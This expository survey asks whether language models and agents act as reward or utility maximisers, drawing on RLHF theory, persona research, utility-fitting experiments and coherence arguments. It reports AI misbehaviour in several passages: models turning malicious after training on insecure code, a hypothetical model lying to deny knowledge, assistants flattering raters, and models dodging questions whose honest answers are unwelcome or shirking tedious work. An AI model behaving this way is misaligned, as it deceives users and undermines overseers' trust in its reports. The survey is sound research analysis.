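Bayes' rule gives the same numbers. The base model's odds of a polite reply are 3 to 7. Multiplying them by 2.72 gives 8.2 to 7, or a probability of 0.54. Someone with a prior of 0.3 that the reply was polite would reach the same probability after seeing evidence that was 2.72 times as probable if the reply was polite as if it was not. A smaller β corresponds to stronger evidence.

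Korbak and colleagues therefore regard the base model as a prior and the reward as evidence. They argue that this view separates choosing a target distribution from choosing how to reach it. For example, developers who want a model that never swears can define the target as the base model's distribution with all replies containing swear words removed. They could train a model to match this target, or leave the base model unchanged and discard every sample that contains a swear word.

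They also argue that the reward isn't what makes the standard method work. Maximising reward without the penalty leads to collapse, and a method that moves a model towards a target distribution without maximising a reward gets comparable results. They acknowledge that their account is preliminary. It doesn't explain, for instance, why the expected reward in one set of experiments rose roughly in line with the square root of the divergence.

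*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the equivalence to agents, with a reward for a whole sequence of states rather than for a single reply. But the equivalence describes the optimum, and real training may stop well short of it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance.

If training reached the optimum, an assistant could still be described as predicting. Its replies would have the probabilities that the base model would give them given some fact about the text, such as that the writer is polite. But nobody has observed such a fact. A score that developers chose takes the place of evidence, and they could have chosen any other score.

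### A reward for every model

Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the rule to calculate a reward from a model:

reward = β × ln(new probability / base probability) + a constant for each prompt

Suppose training goes wrong and the assistant gives sharp replies 90 per cent of the time. With β at 1 and the constant at 0, the formula gives a reward of ln(0.9/0.7), or 0.25, for a sharp reply and ln(0.1/0.3), or −1.10, for a polite one. The assistant is exactly optimal for these rewards. The calculation works for any assistant, as long as the assistant and the base model both give every possible reply a nonzero probability.

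The claim that the assistant maximises a reward relative to its base model is therefore empty if the observer may choose any reward. The result also covers random choices, because the penalty makes any mixture of replies uniquely best for some reward. Shah's scores for the twitching robot could never make random choices strictly best. The Bayesian description has the same weakness, because dividing the new probabilities by the old ones always gives some "evidence" that would justify the change.

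*From r to Q* (2024) extends the result to single tokens. It concludes that for any language model, some reward for individual tokens makes the model's scores for possible next tokens the correct long-run values for an agent that also gains from keeping its choices varied.

Rafailov and colleagues used the formula to train language models. They assumed that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The constant then cancels out, so they could train the model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The formula isn't vacuous in this use, because people's choices restrict the reward and new choices can show that the reward is wrong.

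An observer could also restrict the reward to a simple one, such as 1 for a polite reply and 0 for a sharp one, with the same β on every prompt. If the probability of a polite reply on one prompt is 0.3 for the base model and 0.54 for the assistant, β must be 1. On prompts where the base model is polite with probability 0.1 or 0.6, the assistant should then be polite with probability 0.23 or 0.80 respectively. If the assistant is instead polite with probability 0.6 on the first of these prompts, it isn't maximising this reward with this penalty.

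### Traces of the first stage of training

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, looked for signs of prediction in tasks unrelated to it. They reasoned that a model trained to predict internet text should do better on common tasks than rare ones, and better when the right answer is probable text. They expected the probability of the input to matter too, but less. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including some where each question has one right answer, so probability shouldn't matter.

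These are some of GPT-4's percentages of correct answers:

| Task | What the researchers varied | More probable version | Less probable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | The answer | 51 | 13 |
| Reverse a list of words | The answer | 97 | 53 |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Which variant of Pig Latin | 42 | 23 |
| Encode a sentence in a cipher | The input | 21 | 11 |

One of the ciphers moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence in this cipher as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the researchers moved the letters 12 places instead, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The two ciphers are equally hard, but the first is over 100 times as common in internet text.

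Better performance on common tasks is only weak evidence about prediction, because most learners do better at what they have practised. Better performance when the right answer is probable text is stronger evidence. Suppose a model's rough decoding favours the right word over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong word is 100 times as common in that kind of sentence. A predictor that combines the two will favour the wrong word by 5 to 1. This is sensible for predicting ordinary text but a mistake when the user wants an exact decoding.

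GPT-4 still had these habits after post-training. The study can't show how much post-training weakened them, because McCoy and colleagues left instruction tuning for later work. They conjectured that instruction tuning matters less than pretraining, which takes much longer.

*Embers of Autoregression* compares such habits to human back pain, which biologists attribute partly to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs. The comparison also suggests that a model can make a predictor's mistakes without having accurate prediction as a goal, just as a person can have back pain without trying to walk on all fours.

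A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested o1, a model OpenAI trained specifically to reason. It did much better than earlier models on many of the tasks, but its results still depended on probability in the same ways. This fits the idea that reasoning training makes a predictor more capable without removing its sensitivity to probability. Since o1's training probably included next-word prediction too, the result doesn't show what reasoning training alone would produce.

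False statements are another possible trace. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the objectives used in training would lead models to make errors even if the training data contained none. In one example, none of three popular language models gave the correct title or year for Adam Kalai's dissertation.

Accurate prediction can produce a falsehood. Suppose a model has learned that biographies give a date of birth but has no information about one person's. Its best prediction spreads the probability over about 365 dates. That uncertainty is appropriate, but the program that samples from the model still prints a single date, which is nearly always wrong. Later training can make this worse if it rewards the model's score on a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On that test, guessing the birthday scores 1/365 on average,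 while "I don't know" always scores 0.

However, the paper's analysis doesn't depend on next-word prediction, and it covers reasoning models and systems that search for information. Other training objectives could also lead an assistant to make up a birthday, so the mistake is poor evidence that the assistant still has prediction as an objective.

### Confidence before and after

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70 per cent of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. Cross-entropy loss encourages calibration, but a reward for correct answers doesn't.

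Suppose a base model sees a large group of exam questions as equally difficult. On each question it gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and these answers are right 70 and 30 per cent of the time. Developers then train the model with a reward of 1 for each right answer, so the first answer earns 0.7 on average and the second earns 0.3. With the penalised-reward rule and a β of 0.25, the model's probability for the first answer rises to 0.92, although that answer is still right only 70 per cent of the time. Without a penalty, the probability would rise to 1.

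OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described a loss of this kind. The model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam before post-training, but matched it less well afterwards. The exam example is one possible explanation, but raters could also have favoured confident-sounding answers. Either way, the assistant's probabilities were no longer the best available predictions.

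*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a later paper by Anthropic researchers, reports a comparison that doesn't depend on what a model knows. The model had to continue a user's message that offered Claude one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss, and broke off just before the result. In one version, heads meant a dice problem, a kind of task Claude tends to choose, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time.

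The researchers made 50 versions of the message by varying the tasks and swapping heads and tails. The assistant usually favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50 per cent. The base model's answer is the better prediction, since nothing in the message suggests that the coin is unfair.

The formula for turning a model into a reward can also fit this change. If the base model gave even odds in the dice version, the formula gives "heads" a reward about 4.5β higher than "tails", because ln 88 is about 4.5. But this reward may not correspond to anything developers rewarded, because post-training adjusts the assistant's replies, and here the model was writing the user's message.

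### Whether reward adds steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distinguish prediction from steering in *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that early models such as GPT-2 were trained only to match their training text. But they argue that reinforcement learning makes updates depend on success at a task, so the outputs "also have a quality of steering". In their example, ChatGPT might be able to predict that a dirty joke ends in a swear word, but will often steer it to a different punchline because its training discouraged swearing.

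Suppose a base model starts joke A 60 per cent of the time and joke B 40 per cent of the time. Joke A ends in a swear word 90 per cent of the time, and joke B 10 per cent of the time. One way to prevent swearing is to replace the last word whenever it would be a swear word. The model would then still start joke B 40 per cent of the time.

If developers instead remove every complete joke that contains swearing, 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 of the original probability is left for joke A and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for joke B. The model now starts joke B 86 per cent of the time, because joke B is less likely to contain swearing. Pretraining on fixed text does not reward a model for choosing its first words by what they lead to. A reward for whole answers can, so it can teach the preparation that porby expected to be missing from a model scored at every token.

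But 86 per cent is also the correct prediction of how a joke began, given that it contained no swearing. So an observer can't tell from this behaviour whether the assistant is steering away from swear words or predicting a comedian who avoids them. The causal test that Kenton and colleagues used for the mouse could at least distinguish steering from a habit of starting joke B. If an experimenter changed the jokes so that B usually ended in swearing, an assistant that steers and knows about the change should switch to A.

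Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that an AI trained to be very good at prediction would end up caring about things besides prediction. They think training on prediction alone would eventually produce steering, because a good predictor has to direct its own attention and can sometimes make its predictions come true by acting on the world. But directing attention within a calculation is different from acting on the world, and the evidence from base models so far is mostly about directing attention.

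### Reward as a learned goal

If an assistant does steer, it might be steering towards reward itself. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward is unlikely to be its main goal. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing it without reward. An agent can meet this definition without representing reward internally.

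In his example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever calculations led to that action, and early in training these are likely to be about rubbish and bins. If the robot later discovers the button, it will not have been rewarded for thinking about buttons. Pressing the button itself would also train it to put away less rubbish, so a robot that values tidiness has a reason to leave the button alone.

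Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. In the original CoinRun levels, reaching the right-hand end always accompanied reward. Like Alexander, he also cites evolution as a precedent.

The reply would also imply too much about a chat assistant. If training for a high reward gave a model the goal of reward, its earlier training for a low loss should have given it the goal of prediction. Turner says a loss signal, like a reward, only changes how a network works. In both cases, we need evidence from the trained model to find out what it pursues.

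Some learning algorithms guarantee behaviour that maximises reward, given enough exploration. Turner thinks these guarantees don't apply to real systems, which can't try every action. His essay covers only policy gradients, a family of methods that includes the one developers commonly used for training on ratings. He wrote that he hadn't yet analysed what happens when training starts from a language model. This is a large gap for chat assistants, because a language model has already been trained on text about rewards before it receives any, so further training could strengthen reasoning about reward from the start.

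*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, reports the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter. Part of the disagreement is about what "target" means. A training procedure can search for policies with high reward even if none of the policies it finds would give up completing the task to get the reward alone.

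An assistant trained on ratings might flatter users because it wants high ratings, or because training taught it to flatter. The same causal test can distinguish these explanations. An experimenter could tell the assistant, without training it further, that raters now mark flattery down. If the assistant believes this, it should stop flattering at once only if it wants high ratings.

### The assistant as a character

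A different view is that the goals belong to a character in the text. janus's account of simulators made this idea familiar, and Marks and colleagues develop it in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they recommend asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request.

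This helps explain some odd results. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. A character who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general. Training on much the same answers didn't have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, since a helpful character would write it if asked. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, but on no examples of German answers. The model answered in German when told to be Pangolin.

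One study also found a feature inside GPT-4o that controlled much of the malicious behaviour and was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Outside the chat format, assistants can still behave much like base models. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", with nothing marking them as a user's request, it treated them as part of a computer file and continued the file.

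Most of these results came before the 2026 account, so they are better evidence that it can explain surprising behaviour than that it can predict such behaviour. Marks and colleagues also attribute some behaviour unlike a human's, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to limits in the model's ability to play the character. That may be right, but if every failure to act like a character counts as a mistake in simulating one, the description rules out very little behaviour. Stating in advance which mistakes a limited simulator should make would be more informative.

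Marks and colleagues reject the strictest version of the view, that post-training only conditions a predictor on new evidence. In the coin test, the model's predictions favoured what the Assistant prefers, although the model was writing the user's words. Some internal features also appear only after post-training, though in one study these were under 1 per cent of the total. The coin test result could mean that the model itself has acquired preferences, that the Assistant's traits carry over to other characters, or that the model has learned to predict stories in which the Assistant gets what it prefers.

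They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. At one extreme, which they call the operating system view, the model is a neutral simulator and all the goals belong to its characters. At the other, the model has its own goals and plays the Assistant only to achieve them. In between, post-training might add a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play. For example, if developers rewarded keeping users engaged, the mechanism could learn to switch characters whenever a user lost interest, even if no character wanted to keep the user talking.

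The difference also matters for honesty. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate Alice lying, or it could switch to Bob, who would be telling the truth, whenever the Olympics come up. The user would read the same denial in both cases, so an investigator would have to look for the switch inside the model or ask about another event after 2020 in the same conversation.

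## Language models asked to choose between outcomes

One way to look for an assistant's preferences, whether they belong to the model or to a character it plays, is to ask it to choose between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, asked language models which of two they would prefer, and tested whether a single utility function could account for each model's answers.

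The class of utility functions is restricted because utility may depend only on the outcome described, not on the alternative, the order of the options or earlier questions. The same outcome also appears in many choices, unlike a complete history.

### Fitting a utility to each outcome

The outcomes ranged from "You receive a kayak" to "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". In each prompt, the researchers labelled two of them A and B and told the model to reply with one letter. In most experiments they asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options, so they had a frequency for each pair.

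They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ². The language model behaves as if it draws a utility for each of the two outcomes and picks the higher one:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability, so that Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(2) is 0.98.

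Suppose a model chooses a horse over a kayak 84 per cent of the time, and the kayak over a cloud storage account 84 per cent of the time. If all three variances are equal, it should choose the horse over the storage account 98 per cent of the time. Unequal variances can lower that figure, but never below 84 per cent. A model that chose the horse over the storage account only 60 per cent of the time would not fit the description.

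With 100 outcomes there are 4,950 pairs, and the fit describes the choices between them with only 100 means and 100 variances. Shah saw the same reduction in the utility theorem. If the model always answered a given question the same way, there would be about 10^1490 possible sets of answers, and only about 10^158 of them would be consistent with a ranking of the outcomes. With 500 outcomes, the fit uses 1,000 numbers for 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of the pairs, repeatedly refitting the utilities and choosing new pairs whose utilities looked close or whose outcomes had rarely come up.

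Mazeika and colleagues tested chat models ranging from a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to GPT-4o. The main text reports 23 models, but the appendix lists 33. They measured capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and found that more capable models had firmer preferences and fewer cyclic ones. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, while the largest models produced one in under 1 per cent. Utilities fitted to larger models also more accurately predicted choices that had been left out of the fit.

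*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and 88.9 per cent in the worst case. In three of the four kinds, each outcome included a number of lives saved, so a simple rule such as "prefer the larger number" might explain part of this accuracy.

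*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) favours describing a language model with several rankings of outcomes instead of one. Several rankings can fit more sets of answers than one can, so an improvement is informative only if it appears on choices that weren't used to fit the rankings.

So the description isn't vacuous, but we can infer little from a good fit about what produces the ranking. If a program always picked the longer sentence, its choices would contain no cycles and would fit the Thurstonian model almost perfectly.

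### Lotteries and means to an end

To satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a chooser must do more than rank outcomes. It must also value each lottery at the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues therefore added lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and fitted a utility to each as if it were another outcome. If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of −1, this lottery should have a utility of 0. The gap between the fitted utility and the average shrank as models became more capable, including when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the average over the individual candidates.

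The test is demanding because the spacing of these utilities comes from how much the model's answers vary, while the theorem's spacing comes from choices between lotteries, and the two need not agree. However, part of the trend may be due to noise. Weaker models answer less consistently, and noisy utilities would produce larger gaps regardless of how the models choose between lotteries.

To test for instrumental value, the researchers wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. Suppose that working hard leads to promotion with probability 0.7 and coasting with probability 0.2. If promotion has a utility of 1 and no promotion has a utility of 0, then working hard should have a utility of 0.7 and coasting 0.2. The fitted utilities came closer to this pattern in more capable models. They matched it much less closely when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities,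 such as hard work making promotion less likely.

They read this as evidence that models value some outcomes as means to others. But a model could also have learned people's attitudes toward hard work from its training text. People value hard work partly for its results, so a model that copied their attitudes would show the same pattern without reasoning about what hard work leads to.

The researchers also asked open questions instead of offering two options. For example, they asked which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum, and checked whether it named the one with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60 per cent of the time. This shows that the ranking carries over to open questions, although the model still only has to name a choice.

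### Adding a neutral answer

The most criticized result was about how models value human lives in different countries. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving different numbers of its people, then calculated which numbers had equal utility across countries. By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They noted that the model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

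Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had caused the unequal values. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two rating scales, and averaged the ratings rather than recalculating the exchange rates. The first scale had four points, all of which favoured one country or the other, and it produced unequal values, as in the original study. The second added a midpoint, "No preference", and GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

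The two sets of answers don't fit one utility function over outcomes. If all the countries had equal utility, GPT-4o would split its forced choices evenly, but it doesn't. If they had unequal utilities, it wouldn't keep choosing the midpoint. It is plausible that GPT-4o also values declining to rank lives, perhaps because post-training rewarded it. Accounting for that requires a broader class of utility functions, in which utility depends on what the model is seen to say as well as on who survives.

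The experiment also does not show that the forced choices are random. Someone may sincerely have no view on two brands of tea and still pick the same one each time. An observer could use this consistency to predict the person's forced choices, but would learn very little from it about whether the person would pay extra for that brand.

Khan and colleagues found similar instability when they gave five models survey questions and changed only the presentation, for instance by listing the answer options in reverse. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between human respondents in different countries. When the models rated job applicants' cover letters, their ratings depended on whether the prompt cast them as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

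Mazeika and colleagues had reported much better results from their own checks. GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across seven languages, misspelt prompts, different option labels and long stretches of unrelated software text. The two findings can be reconciled, partly because all of those checks kept the forced choice. Also, when a list includes both an asteroid impact and a fall in global poverty, the large differences dominate the correlation, which can stay high even if close comparisons, such as those between countries, change a good deal.

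The order of the options can also affect the choice. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A", and averaging over both orders did improve the fit for many models. When counting cycles, *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) instead treats choices that depend on position as incoherent, whatever the cause. Averaging also discards information that is useful for prediction. The fitted utilities give even odds for the car against $3,000, while an observer who knows that GPT-4o always answers "A" to this question can predict each answer exactly.

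Later studies have found that both the neutral option and the setting matter. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared models' abstract statements about values with their choices in concrete scenarios. Allowing a neutral answer to the abstract questions removed weak preferences, and the remaining ranking matched the forced choices in scenarios much better. Allowing a neutral answer in the scenarios lowered the match to around zero or below, because many models kept answering "Depends" or "Equal Preference". *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries changes with its deployment context, which is a reason to fit utilities separately for each context.

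### Choices that have consequences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applied the distinction to language models by comparing the principles they state with their decisions in detailed scenarios. Wang and colleagues describe one scenario in which a model was told that it controlled a trolley heading for five people. They object that this is still a hypothetical question, and that the model had no reason to think the choice was real.

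In their own experiments, 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model could do a task with some number of items or with twice as many. Among tasks with equally long outputs, models were usually more likely to choose the shorter version when the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, and they avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. These choices determined what the model did next, unlike a choice between a kayak and a horse.

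The researchers let models write freely, then worked backwards to questions that would draw out similar text. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to every category of real question. Wang and colleagues consider this hard to explain from training objectives. However, because the questions were built to draw out text like what models write unprompted, models may simply pick the question whose answer comes most readily. That would be a natural habit for a system that began as a predictor of text.

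Wang and colleagues also confirmed part of the trend with capability. When models chose between questions, more capable ones had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67, or −0.60 without models strongly biased towards one position). When models chose between professional tasks, the correlation without the strongly biased models was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from zero with 13 models.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it ranks highly. They had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations as entries in a competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged which entry was better without being shown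 the promised outcome. The researchers then changed other parts of the prompt to check that the judges could detect a difference in quality.

| First version | Second version | First version judged better (ties excluded) |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for a strong effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
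| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Larger gaps in utility didn't produce one, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a prompt that mentioned no outcome.

Writing a better essay so that a sponsor saves lives would be an instrumental action. The fitted utilities didn't predict any such action. Perhaps the models didn't believe the sponsor's promise. The last row is some evidence against this, because a promised outcome did affect the writing when it was harmful. But post-training teaches models to avoid helping with harmful projects, and they might do so whether or not they believe the money is real.

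In an online discussion of the study *Do LLMs have desires*, a reader pointed to other work in which models' reported motivation matched the tasks they chose. The reply was that Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and varied only the outcome. A model that reports liking a task may in effect be predicting how well it will do.

Models' stated preferences predict some of their behaviour. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models' stated preferences between entities carried over to donation advice, refusals and task performance. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the advice and refusals followed the preferences, while the effects on performance were mixed or absent. The result for donation advice is unsurprising, because recommending a charity is close to stating a preference for it.

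Games allow another comparison because their payoffs are explicit. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions, then used them to predict outcomes in the final round of each game. The final round has no later round to plan for, so a wrong prediction can't come from misjudging how far ahead the model plans. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own monetary payoff. Errors about the partner's payoff and environmental outcomes varied by game and model.

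An observer can also infer a model's preferences from its decisions instead of asking about them directly. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked a model how likely various facts were and what it would decide, then calculated which penalties for different mistakes would best explain its decisions. Asking for the probabilities separately avoids the problem of invented beliefs that Kosoy raised. According to Wang and colleagues, this work found only moderate coherence.

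### Where the ranking comes from

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, and suggested that overlapping pretraining data was the cause. But all their models had been post-trained, and developers often post-train for similar qualities, so the similarity could have come from either stage. Wang and colleagues also had no base models to compare.

*Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on choices between following a cultural norm and allowing a personal preference. Tuning moved Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, towards personal preference, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards the norm. So post-training can change such choices substantially, and the direction can vary by model.

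Training a model directly on which outcomes to choose also changes its choices. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly, with a language model playing people drawn from US census data, and trained a small Llama model to match the assembly's votes. Its agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. On open questions, it named its highest-utility answer 36.6 per cent of the time before training and 30.0 per cent afterwards. Its open answers therefore seem to have shifted somewhat with its utility ranking, though neither percentage is high.

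Looking inside the models might show whether they represent utility. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal state, to predict an outcome's utility while the model processed the outcome's description. In larger models, the probes did nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. But a probe may succeed by detecting an outcome's topic rather than its utility. If a model ranks every outcome involving asteroids low, a probe that detects mentions of asteroids will correctly predict low utility for those outcomes.

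A later post, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, fitted utilities to a chat model's choices between tasks. The utilities were stable, with a correlation of 0.94 between repeated runs, and probes could predict them from the internal states of both the chat model and its pretrained version. At a commenter's suggestion, the post also tried predicting them from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model produces to summarise a text. The embeddings did almost as well as the pretrained model's internal states, so the probe's success on the pretrained model is weak evidence that pretraining had already given it those preferences.

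### What a good fit supports

If fitted utilities predict 94 per cent of a model's held-out choices, the model will choose roughly as a maximiser of those utilities would when asked about similar outcomes in the same format. This is useful to know when the model will be used in that format. For example, a company that has a model compare job applicants two at a time, with no option to call a tie, should care about a consistent bias even if the model would choose a neutral option when given one.

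A utility function's fit to GPT-4o's stated choices doesn't support the claim that the model would sacrifice ten Americans to save one Japanese person if it were running an ambulance service. In that setting, it would take actions and not just name options, and it could defer to a human dispatcher. Each difference needs to be tested separately. In the closest test so far, promising models an outcome they favoured had no detectable effect on how well they wrote.

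A consistent ranking also can't show whether a model has preferences or predicts the answers of a character who does. A believable character has consistent preferences, so a better predictor should produce fewer cycles and a closer fit, which is the trend Mazeika and colleagues found. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter needs a case where the preferred answer differs from the best prediction. They differ in the coin toss that Marks and colleagues described, and the chat model's answers followed its preference.

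## Agents trained on results

Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an AI system can have any utility function over whole histories, even one that fits a robot twitching at random. But some of these functions may be far more common than others among the systems people build. Agents might remove inconsistencies from their own preferences, customers might pay for systems that get results, and developers might train systems by grading their results. If any of these processes narrows the range of likely utility functions, an observer can narrow the candidates before watching a particular system.

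### An agent that fixes its own preferences

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepted Shah's point that some utility function fits any behaviour, but thought people drew the wrong conclusion from it. A consistent agent could in principle do anything, but it may be much more likely to do some things than others. A utility function that fits a system's behaviour may have nothing to do with what produces that behaviour. If the system's actual preferences conflict, it has a reason to change them, even if its behaviour looks consistent.

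Her example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. An observer could call these choices consistent by supposing that the program likes agreeing to offers. But if the program wants to get a good membership and save the owner money, and weighs these aims differently in each comparison, it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards. It therefore has a reason to settle on one set of weights.

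This assumes that a system has preferences apart from its behaviour. Grace defends the assumption by comparing two couples in parked cars. The first couple is happy to sit there. The second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. They will probably drive off once they resolve the argument.

Grace expects an agent that removes its inconsistencies to end up close to where it started. If the number of blue balls it will trade for a red ball varies from ten to fifteen, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting one particular sequence of red and blue balls. It will also waste less. A company that keeps replacing its chief executive with someone who has different plans spends much of its effort undoing earlier work. Grace therefore thinks that more consistent agents will usually be more goal-directed in the ordinary sense,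 and that few will end up like the twitching robot.

However, an agent can be consistent and still have odd preferences. If it values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days, its own preferences give it no reason to change. The Allais choices could be explained in the same way, by using a different utility function for each day. Grace notes that the agent's owner may object. If the owner won't pay $13 for a red ball and the agent pays $15 for one because it is Tuesday, together they have done worse than they could have. The owner then has a reason to change the agent, but it comes from the owner's preferences, not from the theorem.

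Grace doesn't claim to know how strong these pressures are. People still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. She also isn't sure that an inconsistent agent should, by its own standards, want to become consistent, or that the argument applies to a system with nothing like preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) is also cautious, concluding that advanced AI faces some pressure towards consistency, and arguably towards goal-directedness, if it is at least slightly goal-directed to begin with.

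An agent can also avoid wasteful trades without maximising expected utility. In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales rejects the argument that advanced AI must act as if it maximises expected utility to avoid exploitation. Gaps in an agent's preferences can still leave it open to exploitation. Suppose it prefers a trip to Rome with $50 to the same trip without the money, but has no view on how either compares with mountaineering. Somebody could get it to swap Rome and $50 for mountaineering, then mountaineering for Rome alone, leaving it $50 worse off.

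The agent can prevent this by never accepting something worse than an option it has already given up. It still doesn't rank mountaineering against Rome, so its preferences violate the completeness condition and no utility function over the three options represents them. An observer could describe the agent's behavior with a utility function over histories, but such a function can describe any other behavior too.

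### What customers want

Shah thought that people would probably build systems with goals, because people want results and may find that goal-directed systems are an efficient way to get them. He later said he had come to think it more likely that reinforcement learning would produce very capable AI, which made him expect goal-directed systems more than before. But he still didn't think it was clear that such training would produce them.

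A system can give people the results they want without having goals of its own. Shah's example was Google Maps, which plans routes but doesn't try to gain resources or avoid being switched off. Kosoy objected that Google Maps plans only within the road model its developers supplied. She was concerned with systems that build their own detailed models of the world, and thought any such model would imply that resources are useful for almost any goal.

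Customers may also care how a system gets its results. One contributor to an online forum imagined a bank that starts with a trading program that maximises profit. The bank trains a second program to copy the first, except when the first would break the law, in which case the second makes no trade. The second program could be nearly as profitable as the first, although its utility depends on its actions as well as the money. This description can be used to predict that the second program will do nothing whenever the first would choose an illegal trade, provided somebody decides what is legal without looking at the second program's trades.

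Training this program would be harder than training one to maximise profit, and might take two training runs instead of one. Profit figures are available every day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. The contributor also acknowledged that copying the first program wouldn't help if it were capable enough to cause a disaster before anyone copied it.

In another forum discussion, one commenter doubted that making systems more capable would make them more consistent. The commenter argued that people usually become more capable by studying or earning money, whereas they might resolve inner conflicts by taking long walks and thinking about what they want. One reply was that any kind of mind needs consistency to finish a long task, because it has to direct thousands of steps at the same result.

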